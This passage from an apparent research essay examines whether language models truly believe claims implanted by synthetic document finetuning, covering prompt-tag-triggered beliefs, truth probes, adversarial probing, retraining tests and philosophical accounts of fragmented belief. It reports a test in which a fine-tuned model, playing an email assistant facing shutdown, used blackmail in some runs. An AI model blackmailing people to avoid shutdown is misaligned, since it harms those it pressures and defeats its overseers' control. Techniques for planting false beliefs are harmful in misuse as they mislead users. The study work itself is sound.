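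The misaligned models defended and reasoned from false statements at high rates in every category, including plain errors. But on the probe, the lift in Llama was almost 0.3 for atrocity denial and only 0.01 for plain errors. The defence rate is therefore weak evidence of whether the model has adopted any particular claim. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret the high rate as general rigidity. Training on bad medical advice may have taught the model to stand by any wrong answer it appears to have given, in which case it could be playing the role of a stubborn bad adviser.

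The researchers supplied the false claim as the model's own words, so the 56% doesn't measure how often the model would make such a claim unprompted. The 6% rate of misaligned answers suggests that it usually wouldn't make one.

### A prompt tag that switches a claim on

A model's acceptance of a claim can also depend on a cue when the model has no character to play. For example, Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B to believe whatever claim they put in a tagged part of the prompt.

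The researchers wanted the tag to turn the effect on and off, so they chose the lowest of the three learning rates mentioned earlier. They also mixed in ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim in the tag, paired with the original model's answers. When they trained on documents alone, the effect leaked badly into conversations without a tag.

This result bears on the idea that the model confines new claims to a role. No prompt told the model to pretend, and the researchers included documents about true facts so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. With the right settings, the model still learned to use the claims only when the tag was present. Training can evidently tie a claim to a prompt without any pretence, which makes the simpler explanation of Slocum and colleagues' result more credible. This evidence isn't decisive, because the two experiments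 used different models and very different training data.

With the tag in place, the model often behaved as if the claim were ordinary knowledge. In one example, from a version built on another small model, OLMo-2-7B, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. The user objected that, according to Apple's own history, the company was founded in Cupertino in 1976. The model made up a 2006 rebranding of the Cupertino office and said it had caused the confusion.

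To test resistance more systematically, Sutradhar and Roger had a user ask the model to reconsider and then tell it that authoritative references contradicted the tagged claim. The original model still asserted the claim after both objections in 0.6% of conversations. The trained model did so in 47%, and in 55% after the reinforcement learning that discouraged it from citing the prompt. Models that had each learned a single claim by SDF kept asserting it more often.

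The researchers also looked for signs that the model internally represented the claim as false. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they point towards, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" among the top ten. When the original model had just read a claim in the tag, the count averaged 0.53 for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. In the trained model, the count for false claims was 0.013. If the trained model were only pretending, its count would presumably be closer to the original model's.

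But part of the drop may reflect a general weakening of the signal. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 in the original model and about 0.3 in the trained models. The training therefore made the models less likely to flag falsehoods anywhere in the system prompt, although the effect was strongest inside the tag.

Tying claims to a cue seems to harm the rest of the model's knowledge less than ordinary SDF does. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as the mineral "orrenite" and the "Ondari River", were real. On average, the original model gave a 0.8% probability that they were, and the tag model gave 11.6%. Ordinary SDF models gave 34.3%, even though each had learned only one false claim.

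A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, treated the tag differently. After training on 1,000 or more tagged claims, it acted on them about 90% of the time, but the share of answers in which it did so without citing the prompt was at most 20%. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly following the tag. This is close to Bratman's acceptance in a context, since the model used the claims as premises and usually cited the prompt as their source.

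The researchers are also cautious about claims about the model's own situation. In one test, the 27B model, after the additional reinforcement learning, played an email assistant that learns it will soon be shut down and has the means to blackmail the executive responsible. It used blackmail in 13 of 120 runs when the tag was empty, and in 8 of 120 when the tag said that the scenario was real. The model rarely suspected a test, so the tag had little suspicion to reduce. The researchers do not claim that the model believed such statements, because a model that only went along with them would behave the same way.

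### When a role's claims become the model's own

Some researchers think a chat model is always playing a character, and that the helpful assistant is just the character its developers trained it to play most. Sturgeon and colleagues take this view as one of their starting points. If it is right, the model is playing a role even when it gives the correct baking temperature, so making a claim within a role doesn't by itself show that the model doesn't believe it.

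Whatever the answer to that question, the assistant differs from Aristotle in two ways. The model plays the assistant by default but plays Aristotle only when asked. What the assistant takes to be true also guides nearly all of the model's work, from writing code for an oven to answering exam questions, while Aristotle's astronomy affects what the model writes only until the scene ends.

This suggests a working standard in which a role's claims count as the model's own to the extent that the role appears without a cue and the model doesn't return to its original claim under ordinary changes of setting, such as a new task, a risk of harm or a request to answer out of character. Suppose a Darwin model affirms the aether in 90% of relevant answers with the Darwin prompt. The claim is role-bound if that figure falls to 5% without the prompt, but if it falls only to 80%, it makes little sense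 to keep attributing the claim to Darwin instead of the model.

By this standard, plausible claims a model learns through SDF mostly count as its own, since they need no cue and survive most changes of setting. The claims tied to Sutradhar and Roger's tag don't meet it, because they are meant to disappear when the tag is absent. But "pretence" describes them poorly, since inside the tag the model shows few signs of still treating the original claim as true.

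It is unclear how deeply Open Character Training changes a model's beliefs, because Sturgeon and colleagues left the character's system prompt in place when they tested the models they had trained. The 62.3% defence rate shows that the model holds firmly to the claims while a prompt tells it to be Darwin, but not what it would say about light if a student asked for help with physics homework. The misaligned models needed no such prompt, which makes the comparison uneven in another way.

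The obvious next test would be to remove the prompt. Another test draws on Van Leeuwen's account, in which factual beliefs also supply the background to pretence. A child who pretends to be a pilot still assumes that dropped things fall. Researchers could ask the Darwin model to play a physics teacher in 2026 and explain how sunlight reaches the Earth. If the teacher mentioned the aether, the claim would have spread from the Darwin role into the background that the model uses for other roles.

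## Whether the original claim survives inside the model

A fine-tuned model that answers 450°F in every test may still contain the information that cakes bake at 350°F. Training could have done one of three things to that information.

- **Overwriting.** The implanted claim has replaced the original one, and the weights no longer contain enough information to produce it.
- **Suppression.** The weights still contain the original claim, but something the model learned in training keeps it out of the answers.
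- **Coexistence.** The weights contain both claims, and cues in the context determine which one the model uses.

| | Internal activations | Retraining on the original claim |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | The implanted claim registers as true and the original as false in every context | About as slow as teaching the model a new claim |
| Suppression | The original claim still registers as true, at least in some layers, while the model denies it | Fast, with the claim returning in all contexts together |
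| Coexistence | The claim that registers as true depends on the context | Fast, but the implanted claim may persist in contexts that the retraining didn't cover |

Information can remain after belief in it is gone. Someone who has given up astrology still remembers which dates belong to Leo. The reasoning model that called 350°F common advice before settling on 450°F may likewise have kept the original claim as a fact about what people say.

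Slocum and colleagues don't change the model's own weights. They train an adapter, a smaller set of numbers added to those weights, and deleting it restores the original model exactly. The original claim therefore survives in a trivial sense. The important question is whether the model can still produce that claim with the adapter in place.

Training probably doesn't need to erase everything the model knew about a subject to implant a claim, since very small adapters can do it. A square weight matrix with 8,192 rows contains about 67 million numbers. The researchers usually used adapters of rank 64, which change that matrix using about a million numbers, but rank-1 adapters, which use only 16,384, also implanted claims after ten passes over the documents. A small change could still cancel one particular link, such as the one between cakes and 350°F, much as direct editing methods like AlphaEdit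 do.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe tests for a pattern in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues built their standard probe in five steps.

1. **Collect statements.** They used DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts descriptions of real things into 14 categories. Each prompt gave a description, such as that Líneas Aéreas La Urraca was a Colombian airline, and two possible categories. Ending it with the right category ("company") made a true statement, and ending it with a wrong one ("plant") made a false statement. They used 200 statements.
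2. **Record activations.** They ran each statement through the fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B and saved the activations at the last token, where the model has processed the whole statement. They used layer 35 of the model's 80 layers, which gives a list of 8,192 numbers per statement.
3. **Fit a classifier.** Logistic regression computes P(true) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))), where x is the list of activations, w is a list of 8,192 coefficients and b is a constant. The fitting procedure chooses w and b so that true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. The list w then defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and statements further along it look more true to the probe.
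4. **Check it on other subjects.** With 8,192 coefficients and 200 examples, a classifier can separate almost any two groups, so success on those examples proves little. The researchers confirmed that the probe also worked on other collections of simple true and false statements.
5. **Apply it to the implanted claim.** They took 40 multiple-choice questions about the claim and made two statements from each, one ending in the original answer and one in the implanted answer.

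A question counts towards the implanted claim only if the probe classifies the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false. A probe that guessed at random would meet both conditions a quarter of the time.

### The standard probe's results

SDF reversed the probe's classifications for all but the most egregious claims, so the probe classified the implanted answers as true and the original answers as false. In a summary of their paper, Slocum and colleagues interpret this kind of error as a sign that the model genuinely believes the implanted claim.

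Prompting also reversed the classifications, so the result does not establish that fine-tuning overwrote the original claim. A prompt changes no weights, so the prompted model still contained the original claim even though the probe classed it as false. The probe must therefore be measuring how the model treats a statement at that moment, which may differ from what its weights contain.

When the warning about false fine-tuning was added to the probe test, the probe's score for the implanted claims fell more in the prompted models than in the SDF models, which supports this interpretation. The prompted model is a simple case of coexistence, with one claim in the weights and the other in the prompt, and the warning shifts which of them registers as true. The smaller shift after SDF suggests that the original claim is harder to bring back, though not necessarily gone. The gravity model calculates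 with the false law but rejects it in a critique. If the true and false laws coexist in this model, the probe's classification should change between those two tasks, which researchers could check by probing the same statement of the law in both.

There is also some doubt about what the probe detects. The last token of each test statement is the chosen answer, such as the letter B. If the model was about to choose B anyway, the activations may only reflect that the expected answer has appeared. The probe could have learned to detect this, since its training statements were also choices between two options. Its results would then add little to the model's stated answers. In the experiments with historical characters, a truth probe did separate what was true from what the character would accept, so this problem doesn't affect every probe.

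Slocum and colleagues also tried the probe on ordinary chat exchanges, 40 that followed the original claim and 40 that followed the implanted one. The SDF and prompted models got more moderate scores for the implanted claim. But the original model, which had not been trained on false claims, also scored high, so the probe probably works less well in this format.

Some errors on implanted claims could also come from the general blurring of true and false mentioned earlier. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that after training on false claims, no single direction separates true statements from false ones as cleanly as before. Slocum and colleagues partly guard against this by fitting their probe to the fine-tuned model and checking it on ordinary statements.

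Measuring the probe score throughout training would be better evidence than measuring it only at the end. If the model started to answer 450°F while the probe still classified 350°F as true, that would suggest suppression. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) introduced a framework and dataset for the closely related question of whether repeated exposure to confident falsehoods during continued pretraining shifts a model's internal representations away from the truth.

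### Probes trained on implanted claims

A probe trained only on ordinary statements might miss a feature that distinguishes implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues therefore designed a stricter test, which they call adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, and left 20 other subjects untouched. They trained each probe on layer 15 activations from 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one.

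Half of the implanted claims are true, so this probe can't succeed by labeling every implanted claim false. Its direction has to separate implanted falsehoods from true claims, whether implanted or not, and also has to work on a subject absent from its training data.

| Class of implanted claim | Standard probe, Llama 3.3 70B | Adversarial probe, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Mostly classes it as true | Misses every claim |
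| Before the cutoff | Mostly classes it as true | Misses 3 of 5 |
| Subtle | Mostly classes it as true | Detects it |
| Egregious | Detects the most egregious | Detects it |

The missed claims are weaker evidence of overwriting than they appear. For events after the cutoff, the model had never learned an original claim, so the result is compatible with all three possibilities. For events before the cutoff, the model may have learned the original claim only weakly. One implanted claim, for example, is that Jedek, a language spoken in Malaysia, became extinct in 2022, and a model with 8 billion parameters may have learned very little about Jedek. A linear probe on one layer can also miss information that the model stores in another layer or in a more complicated form.

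The detected claims don't show that the original claim survived, either. The probe tested on gravity was trained only on statements about other subjects, so it can only detect features that implanted falsehoods on different subjects share. A model could have lost the inverse-square law and still have those features, or it could have kept the law in a form the probe wouldn't detect.

The two columns of the table also come from different models. The larger model learned one claim at a time from documents mixed with web text. The smaller one learned 40 claims from 40,000 documents each, or 1.6 million in total, with no web text because of the cost. Slocum and colleagues defend using the smaller model by noting that uptake stays level or rises with model size in their other experiments. That makes it unlikely that SDF works only on small models, but it doesn't show that the two models represent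 the claims the same way.

### What the adversarial probe may be detecting

A difference that a probe detects may be a trace of the synthetic text rather than a sign of disbelief. Slocum and colleagues removed the implanted true claims from the probe's training data, which let the probe use any sign that a claim came from synthetic documents. The probe then got better at detecting the false claims about events before the cutoff, but it still mostly classified two of the five as true. It also still classified all the claims about events after the cutoff as true.

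SDF leaves other traces of this kind. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, Slocum and colleagues ran 2,000 ordinary web texts through the model before and after SDF and averaged the difference in activations. The difference pointed towards words related to the implanted claim, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When they added more of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training documents. Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the effect. The model in the adversarial test was fine-tuned without web text, so its traces may be stronger than those of a typical SDF model.

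The implanted true claims should control for many of these traces, because the researchers also implanted them with SDF. They control less well for the surprised tone of synthetic documents, which probably arises because the model writing them presents the claim as a striking discovery. If documents about false claims sound more surprised than documents about true ones, a probe can separate false claims from true ones by surprise alone.

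To see what the probe relied on, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks each activation into a few components, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognizable kind of text. The researchers trained a simpler probe on the same 60 subjects, measured how closely its direction matched each feature, and inspected the 20 strongest matches by hand. A positive value means that the feature counts towards "true", and a negative value means that it counts towards "false".

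| What the feature responds to | Match with the probe |
|---|---|
| False statements about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and other unsupported ideas | −0.29 |
| Hypothetical questions that defy physics, such as lifting an elephant with a helium balloon | −0.26 |
| Cautious or traditional choices | +0.31 |
| Classification labels, such as "true" and "false" | +0.33 |
| Being normal or typical, for instance in statistics | +0.34 |

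The probe also had to separate true from false statements about the 20 untouched subjects, and any probe that does so is likely to use features for false statements. The presence of these features therefore doesn't establish that the implanted claims activate them, or that the model disbelieves those claims.

The feature for hypotheticals is more interesting, because it would fit a model that uses the claim as a premise without accepting it as fact. A simpler explanation is that a claim can resemble a hypothetical whether or not the model believes it. For example, one of the egregious claims is that some honeybees break the sound barrier when they defend their colony, which resembles a hypothetical question about physics.

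Similarly, the feature for being normal may just reflect how the documents describe the claim. People can be certain that a day on Venus lasts longer than its year and still find it strange. Researchers could test this by applying the probe to surprising truths from the model's pretraining. If the probe classed those as false too, it would be detecting surprise rather than disbelief.

Another test would be to shift the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model went back to 350°F. If its answers stayed the same, the probe would be detecting a difference that the model doesn't use. The difference could still matter later. Slocum and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable model that knew about SDF might notice such traces and infer that the associated claims were false.

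### Storing the same information twice

Coexistence requires a model to keep two accounts of one subject without reconciling them. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) shows that training can produce something similar, at least in small models. The paper uses "compartmentalization" to mean a model's failure to share what it learns between different presentations of the same content. In the extreme case, the model learns and stores the content separately for each presentation.

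Howe and Wingate created this situation deliberately by giving their models several copies of the same vocabulary. The word "apple" in one copy and "apple" in another were unrelated symbols at the start of training. Each copy got an equal share of ordinary web text, so their statistics were identical and a model that used this could learn everything once. They trained models from scratch at six sizes, from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters.

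The models mostly failed to use the overlap. A 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many training steps to reach a given accuracy with eight vocabularies as with one. Fully separate learning would take about eight times as many, so the model shared some of what it learned across vocabularies, but far from all of it. Models trained with more vocabularies also ended up predicting text less well.

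Training didn't produce a shared solution, even though one existed. When the researchers gave matching words identical starting values in every vocabulary, the disadvantage of having several vocabularies disappeared, although training could still make those values diverge. When they instead duplicated the word representations of a finished single-vocabulary model, it recovered its earlier performance after only 2% more training.

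Howe and Wingate then added pairs of passages that presented the same text in two vocabularies. The models quickly learned to translate between the two, but in most conditions this didn't make them better at predicting ordinary text. With eight vocabularies, enough paired text did help. At the largest size, it helped only when the pairs made up half of the training data.

In another experiment, Howe and Wingate trained a 35-million-parameter model on facts about 15,000 invented people, presented as short biographies, questions and answers, or both. They then measured how often the model could supply a fact when continuing a biography.

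| Training text | Facts recalled in a biography |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, with separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
| Both formats, with one vocabulary | 18.8% |

The model recalled facts in the question format almost perfectly in every condition that included that format. The two formats stated the same facts but competed for the model's capacity, and the model learned the question format at the expense of the other. When the formats used separate vocabularies, the model could recall almost none of the facts it had learned in one format when tested in the other.

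These results make it more plausible that two claims can coexist in a model, because training by next-word prediction doesn't automatically merge two representations of a subject, even when merging would improve the predictions. The translation result is especially relevant to the gravity case. A model that can convert one presentation into another may still process them separately, so a model might also be able to compare two laws of gravity without using one to correct the other. Howe and Wingate also cite evidence that frontier models can complete many facts in Wikipedia-like text but can't supply them when asked a question. A model's failure to give a fact in its answers therefore doesn't prove that the fact is gone from its weights.

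But Howe and Wingate didn't study implanted falsehoods. Their presentations agreed with each other, while an implanted claim contradicts the original. Their presentations also used separate vocabularies, which gave the model a perfect cue for telling them apart. SDF documents use the same words as the rest of the model's training data, which should make it easier for the model to connect the new claim with the old one. Howe and Wingate caution that the effect may disappear in larger models, and they don't claim that duplicate storage causes similar failures elsewhere.

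Some results from SDF count against the simplest version of the idea, in which models store an implanted claim only with the documents used to teach it. Models also use the claim in oven code and in answers in Korean. If there are two stores, they are probably divided by kind of task, such as calculation and critique, rather than by document format.

### Retraining as a test

Retraining a model can reveal information that its answers don't show. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and waited until he could no longer recite them. He relearned them faster than he had first learned them, so some memory must have remained. He called the difference *savings*.

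The same reasoning applies to a model. If training suppressed the original claim, retraining only has to remove whatever blocks it. If training overwrote the claim, retraining has to supply the information again. Researchers could measure the savings as

savings = 1 − (documents needed to restore the original claim) / (documents needed to teach a comparable new claim).

If a model returned to its original claim after 1,000 documents but needed 5,000 to learn a new claim, the savings would be 0.8.

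A comparable claim is hard to find. The inverse-square law might return quickly even if training had overwritten it, because the model could reconstruct it from the orbits of the planets and other supporting facts it still knows. Fast recovery would then show only that those facts survived. Arbitrary facts avoid this problem because a model can't reconstruct them from anything else.

An invented subject would allow a fair comparison. Researchers could teach one model that the river on a fictional island flows north, then implant the claim that it flows south. They would teach a second model only that it flows south, adjusting its training until both models held that claim equally firmly. They would then train both on the same documents saying that the river flows north. If the first model switched sooner, some of what it originally learned must have survived.

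Savings alone wouldn't distinguish suppression from coexistence, since the original claim survives in both. Retraining the model in a single setting might help tell them apart. For the cake claim, researchers could retrain the model with exam questions and then test it on oven code. If something was blocking the original claim everywhere, removing it should bring back 350°F in both settings. If cues were selecting between two claims, the model might give 350°F in the exam and still program 450°F. The test isn't conclusive, because new training can also spread from one setting to another by ordinary generalization.

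Retraining on text that never states the original claim would give stronger evidence. Suppose a model that had learned the false Kansas result were retrained only on documents that correct errors about other subjects. If it then said that 59% of Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, the figure must have been in its weights all along, because those documents don't contain it.

In *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, a small independent project for the AI safety training organization BlueDot Impact, Le-Cascarino studies whether beliefs implanted by SDF can be reversed. The study tracks the model's "distinguish accuracy", presumably how often it picks the true version of a claim over the false one, through an insertion phase and a reversal phase. It covers 34 eligible questions and groups insertion outcomes by the claim's theme and reversal outcomes by the style in which the documents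 frame their message. It also examines the asymmetry between the two phases.

Reversal might be faster than insertion because the original claim survived, but also because true claims are usually more plausible to the model and plausible claims need fewer documents. As the title indicates, the two phases also differ in how closely the training targets the claims, so any difference in speed might not be due to direction alone.

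The small number of questions also limits precision. With 34 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 0.09. Dividing the questions into four equal groups would raise it to about 0.17 within each group, so only large differences between themes or framing styles would be detectable.

If each question offers two options, a model that knows nothing about the subject will still be right half the time. A rise in accuracy from 10% to 50% during reversal could therefore mean that the model has lost the implanted claim without recovering the original one. Open-ended questions would help to show whether it has recovered the original, because a model is unlikely to guess 59% for Kansas.

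## Whether compartmentalized belief is a third category

If a fine-tuned model can still produce both its original claim and the implanted one, it isn't obvious which the model believes. It might believe each for different purposes. Philosophers have described people in this condition since the 1980s and call it *fragmentation*.

### Two maps of Princeton

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis used his own beliefs as an example. He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran east–west and that a nearby railroad ran north–south, each to within 20 degrees. He also believed that the two were nearly parallel. These three beliefs can't all be true, because a street and a railroad running in those directions would meet at an angle of at least 50 degrees.

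Lewis explained that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, which were active in different situations. The belief about the street belonged to one fragment, the belief about the railroad to another, and the belief that they were parallel to both. No fragment contained all three, so he never believed the contradiction. Once he put the fragments together, he gave up his beliefs about both compass directions and concluded that the street and the railroad run northeast–southwest.

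Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how such a person would behave. When someone on Nassau Street asks him which way is north, he points across the street. When someone on the train asks, he points along the track. Egan argues that describing him with a single set of inconsistent beliefs gets his behavior wrong. Someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible might give up or choose directions at random, but this person always follows a sensible map. The philosopher Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer. Egan prefers Seth Yalcin's version, in which belief is an atlas and we choose a map from it for each occasion.

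If a person's beliefs are divided into fragments, we can't predict what they will do unless we also know which fragment they use when. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, record this in an *access table*. Each row pairs a kind of choice with the information the person can use in making it. In one example, a witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police lineups, but describes a fat man without a beard when she works with a sketch artist. A second witness does the reverse. Both believe that the culprit had a beard and also that he didn't, so a detective who had only a list of each witness's beliefs couldn't predict which of them would pick bearded men out of a lineup.

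Some rows in an access table are blank. Another of Elga and Rayo's characters, Jack, can give his neighbor's apartment number when he hears her name, but can't think of her name when he hears the number. He has no conflicting belief about who lives there. A conflict requires two rows with incompatible information, as in the witness's table.

These accounts suggest a stricter definition of compartmentalized belief. A model has compartmentalized belief about a matter if:

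1. two incompatible claims each guide its reasoning and actions, and not only its statements, in some contexts;
2. the kind of context predicts which claim it will use, including on new questions;
3. it doesn't rely on one claim to decide when to go along with the other.

The first condition excludes Jack's kind of forgetfulness, and the second excludes a model whose answers vary at random. The third excludes liars and actors, who use their real beliefs to keep up the act.

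The definition of compartmentalized belief doesn't require two separate stores in the model's weights. Lewis left open whether his fragments came from how he stored his beliefs or how he used them. Elga and Rayo say that an access table shows what information someone can use, but not what mechanism makes it available. Two beliefs coexisting in the weights would be one such mechanism.

### What the gravity model believes

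For models trained on the inverse-cube law of gravity, the published results suggest a table like this.

| Task | Law the model uses |
|---|---|
| Solving physics problems | Inverse-cube |
| Estimating how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars | Inverse-cube |
| Finding the error in a text that states the inverse-cube law | Inverse-square |
| Choosing between descriptions of the two laws | Inverse-square |

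The table combines results from two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The third row also rests on the assumption that the model had the real law in mind, because Slocum and colleagues say only that it identified the inverse-cube law as false.

Whether such a model believes the inverse-cube law depends on the rule for attributing beliefs. Lewis counted something as true according to a body of beliefs if at least one fragment contains it. By that rule the model believes both laws, though not their conjunction. He also allowed a stricter rule that requires every fragment to contain it, and by that rule the model believes neither law. It would still believe that gravity weakens with distance, since the two laws agree on that.

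Elga and Rayo don't endorse the "at least one fragment" rule, which Robert Stalnaker had relied on in 1984. They think we can say that someone believes a claim if her access table predicts enough of the behavior people would expect from a believer. By that standard the gravity model is a borderline case. The choice of rule affects whether we say the model "believes" the claim, but not what we predict it will do next, because that depends only on the table.

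Researchers could test how well the gravity model keeps the two laws separate by giving it a task that needs both, such as calculating the length of the Moon's orbit and comparing the result with the calendar. Newton tested his own law on the Moon, which is about 60 Earth radii away. Objects at the Earth's surface fall with an acceleration of 9.8 meters per second squared. Under the inverse-square law, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 9.8/60², or about 0.0027 meters per second squared, which matches its actual 27-day orbit. Under the inverse-cube law, the acceleration would be 9.8/60³, or about 0.000045, and an orbit would take about 210 days.

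Lewis held that people avoid trouble with their inconsistencies by not reasoning from mixtures of fragments, but this task requires mixing them. The model might drop one of the laws or invent something to reconcile them. Even if it dropped the false law, the repair might not last. Lewis's beliefs changed for good when he saw his mistake, but a chat model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so the model will start the next one with both laws again. Elga and Rayo argue in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) that rationality requires ordinary agents to often reason in ways that make their minds more unified. A model can reason this way, but it can't keep the result without further training or some record of the conversation. Compartments may therefore last longer in models than in people.

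### The argument for a third category

The case for treating these models separately has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A model has revised its belief only if the implanted claim governs its reasoning and action across contexts.
2. A model is misreporting only if a contrary claim governs its reasoning and action while it asserts the implanted one.
3. In some trained models, each of two incompatible claims governs inference and action in its own contexts.
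4. These models therefore fit neither category.

### How far a revision has to reach

The first premise may be too strict about what counts as a revision. Egan describes a friend whose power went out during a movie. The friend went upstairs to check email instead and tried to turn on the computer. The friend knew that the power was out but failed to apply this knowledge to the computer. Perhaps the gravity model has likewise revised its belief about gravity but fails to apply the new law when it critiques a text.

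The two cases differ in what happens when someone raises the subject. If you asked Egan's friend whether a computer needs electricity, the mistake would end at once, because attention brings the neglected information into use. The gravity model instead drops the new law when the law itself becomes the topic, so its failure isn't forgetfulness.

One could also relax the premise and say that a model has revised its belief if the new claim governs most contexts. But Egan points out that there is no straightforward way to compare how much behavior different fragments guide. A tutor who uses the gravity model for homework problems would see the inverse-cube law nearly every time, while an editor who uses it to check textbooks would hardly ever see it. Whether the model counts as having revised its belief would therefore depend on who was using it.

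We can fairly say that the model has revised its belief for calculations. Calling that belief compartmentalized means also saying that the model still uses the original law in other contexts.

### When saying and doing come apart

Stalnaker's example of a chess player is a problem for the second premise. In Egan's version, Ron plays expert chess in a common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. His advice contradicts the beliefs guiding his play at that moment, so he fits the premise's description of misreporting, yet he isn't trying to mislead anyone. Elga and Rayo give a more familiar example. Bicycle riders typically start a right turn by steering left, but most of them will say they steer right when they explain how to ride.

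A model that recommends 450°F in conversation but programs ovens at 350°F could therefore be a liar or be like Ron. The difference depends on whether it could have said 350°F in the conversation. The cyclist can use their knowledge to steer but not to explain how, while a liar could give the true answer but withholds it. So the second premise should also require that the contrary claim be available to the model when it makes the assertion.

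To test whether assertion is a compartment of its own, researchers could ask the model for the temperature in many ways and give it good reasons to get it right. If 350°F never appeared in its explanations but always appeared in its code, assertion would probably be a separate compartment.

The amended premise still doesn't fit the gravity model well. The true law was evidently available to the model during critiques. It is harder to say whether the law was also available, and withheld, during the physics problems. The planet estimates are only modest evidence that it wasn't, since a liar would have had little reason to change them.

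The gravity case mixes revision in some contexts with no revision in others, so it doesn't quite fit the view that compartmentalized belief is a mixture of the two original categories, revision and misreporting. When the model calculates, it states and uses the inverse-cube law, which looks like revision. When it critiques, it rejects that law and behaves like a model that nobody has fine-tuned, so it isn't misreporting in the sense of asserting the implanted claim.

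The model could be misreporting in the other direction if it still relied on the inverse-cube law during the critique and called it false only because the prompt asked for an error. The model answers an open question again after its critique, which partly checks for this, and Slocum and colleagues count the physics problems among those questions. The scores fell for the least plausible claims, so the rejection seems to have carried over into the second answer. But that answer comes straight after the critique, so it isn't independent of it.

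The mixture objection is right about single answers. In any one context, a model's answer either matches what the model relies on or doesn't, so no third category is needed. Compartmentalized belief describes the model's whole pattern across contexts. The category is useful because calling the whole model "revised" or "misreporting" doesn't let us predict its next answer.

### Compartments or habits

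The experiments support one side of the third premise better than the other. The inverse-cube law guides the model's calculations and indirect estimates, but the evidence that the inverse-square law guides anything is limited to the model's judgments about texts and the answers it gives immediately afterward. A stronger test would ask the model for code that keeps a satellite in orbit, once by itself and once as part of a safety review. If the model used the inverse-cube law in the first program and the inverse-square law in the second, each law would be guiding an action. Without such evidence, the gravity model only partly meets the first condition of the definition.

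Norby argues more generally, in *Against fragmentation*, that talk of fragments merely redescribes the behavior it seems to explain. Suppose a theorist claims that people act on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. If "active" just means that they are acting on the belief, the claim is only that people act on a belief whenever they act on it. To say anything more, psychologists have to find out which circumstances lead people to use the belief. Norby thinks they could then predict behavior from those circumstances without appealing to fragments.

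This worry is serious because if each of ten contexts can call up either of two claims, a table with ten rows can fit any of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. Elga and Rayo recognize the danger and want rows that are fine enough to account for most of a person's rational behavior but coarse enough to describe it systematically.

For the gravity model, a table with just two rows, calculation and critique, is worth testing because it could easily turn out to be wrong. Researchers could choose ten new calculation tasks and ten new critique tasks and write down the table's prediction for each in advance. If the compartments are real, the simpler rule that the model always uses the inverse-cube law will be right only ten times, and the table has to be right clearly more often than that.

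If each fragment contains everything that follows logically from its contents, as Lewis was inclined to think, related beliefs should come into use together. A list of habits doesn't predict this. To test it, researchers could choose many kinds of task and, within each, ask two questions in separate conversations: how strong gravity is at twice the distance, and whether a planet nudged off its orbit will spiral away.

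Suppose each answer follows the implanted law in half of the tasks. The answers will then agree with each other in about half of the tasks if they come from unrelated habits, and in nearly all of them if they belong to one fragment.

The result might well favor habits over beliefs. In a 2026 blog post on modeling limited access to information, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz warns that awkward data sometimes reflect lower-level facts with no simple, systematic description. If the gravity model's answers varied independently, it would be better to describe it as having many separate habits about gravity than as having two sets of beliefs.

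Norby also objects that acting on a claim in some circumstances isn't enough for belief. In an example he adapts from Stalnaker, someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving, although you know the tooth isn't gold. This is acceptance in a context, which Bratman distinguished from belief.

The third condition of the definition is meant to exclude such cases. You know throughout that the tooth isn't gold, and you would say so if you had to describe the man to the police. The gravity model might similarly accept the inverse-cube law for the sake of a calculation. The earlier harm scenarios don't rule this out, because they gave evidence of belief over pretence only for the more plausible claims. A calculation with lives at stake, such as one for an engine burn that keeps a crewed spacecraft in orbit, would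 be a fairer test.

### One believer or several

In a footnote, Egan asks how fragmented a thinking subject can be and still be a single subject. Two agents could share a body, with one controlling it by day and the other by night. Chat models might be like this if they always speak through a character. A character who solves physics problems might believe the inverse-cube law, while a skeptical reviewer might believe the inverse-square law. Each character's beliefs would be consistent, so nobody's beliefs would be compartmentalized.

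A character has an identity, a manner and opinions on many subjects, while the compartments at issue here concern only gravity and whatever depends on it. A critique prompt that brings in a new character should therefore also change the model's tone, its account of who it is, or its views on unrelated matters. Researchers could test for this with the questionnaire Sturgeon and colleagues used in their work on historical roles. It has five questions about identity and five open questions about worldview, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The gravity model could answer it once after a physics problem and once after a critique. If the answers stayed the same while the model's law of gravity changed, there would be little reason to think that a second character had appeared.

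Even if the characters did change, a developer would still release one set of weights, and users would get whichever character their request triggered. People who depend on the model would need the access table just as much, although it would describe a group of believers instead of one.

### If models have no beliefs

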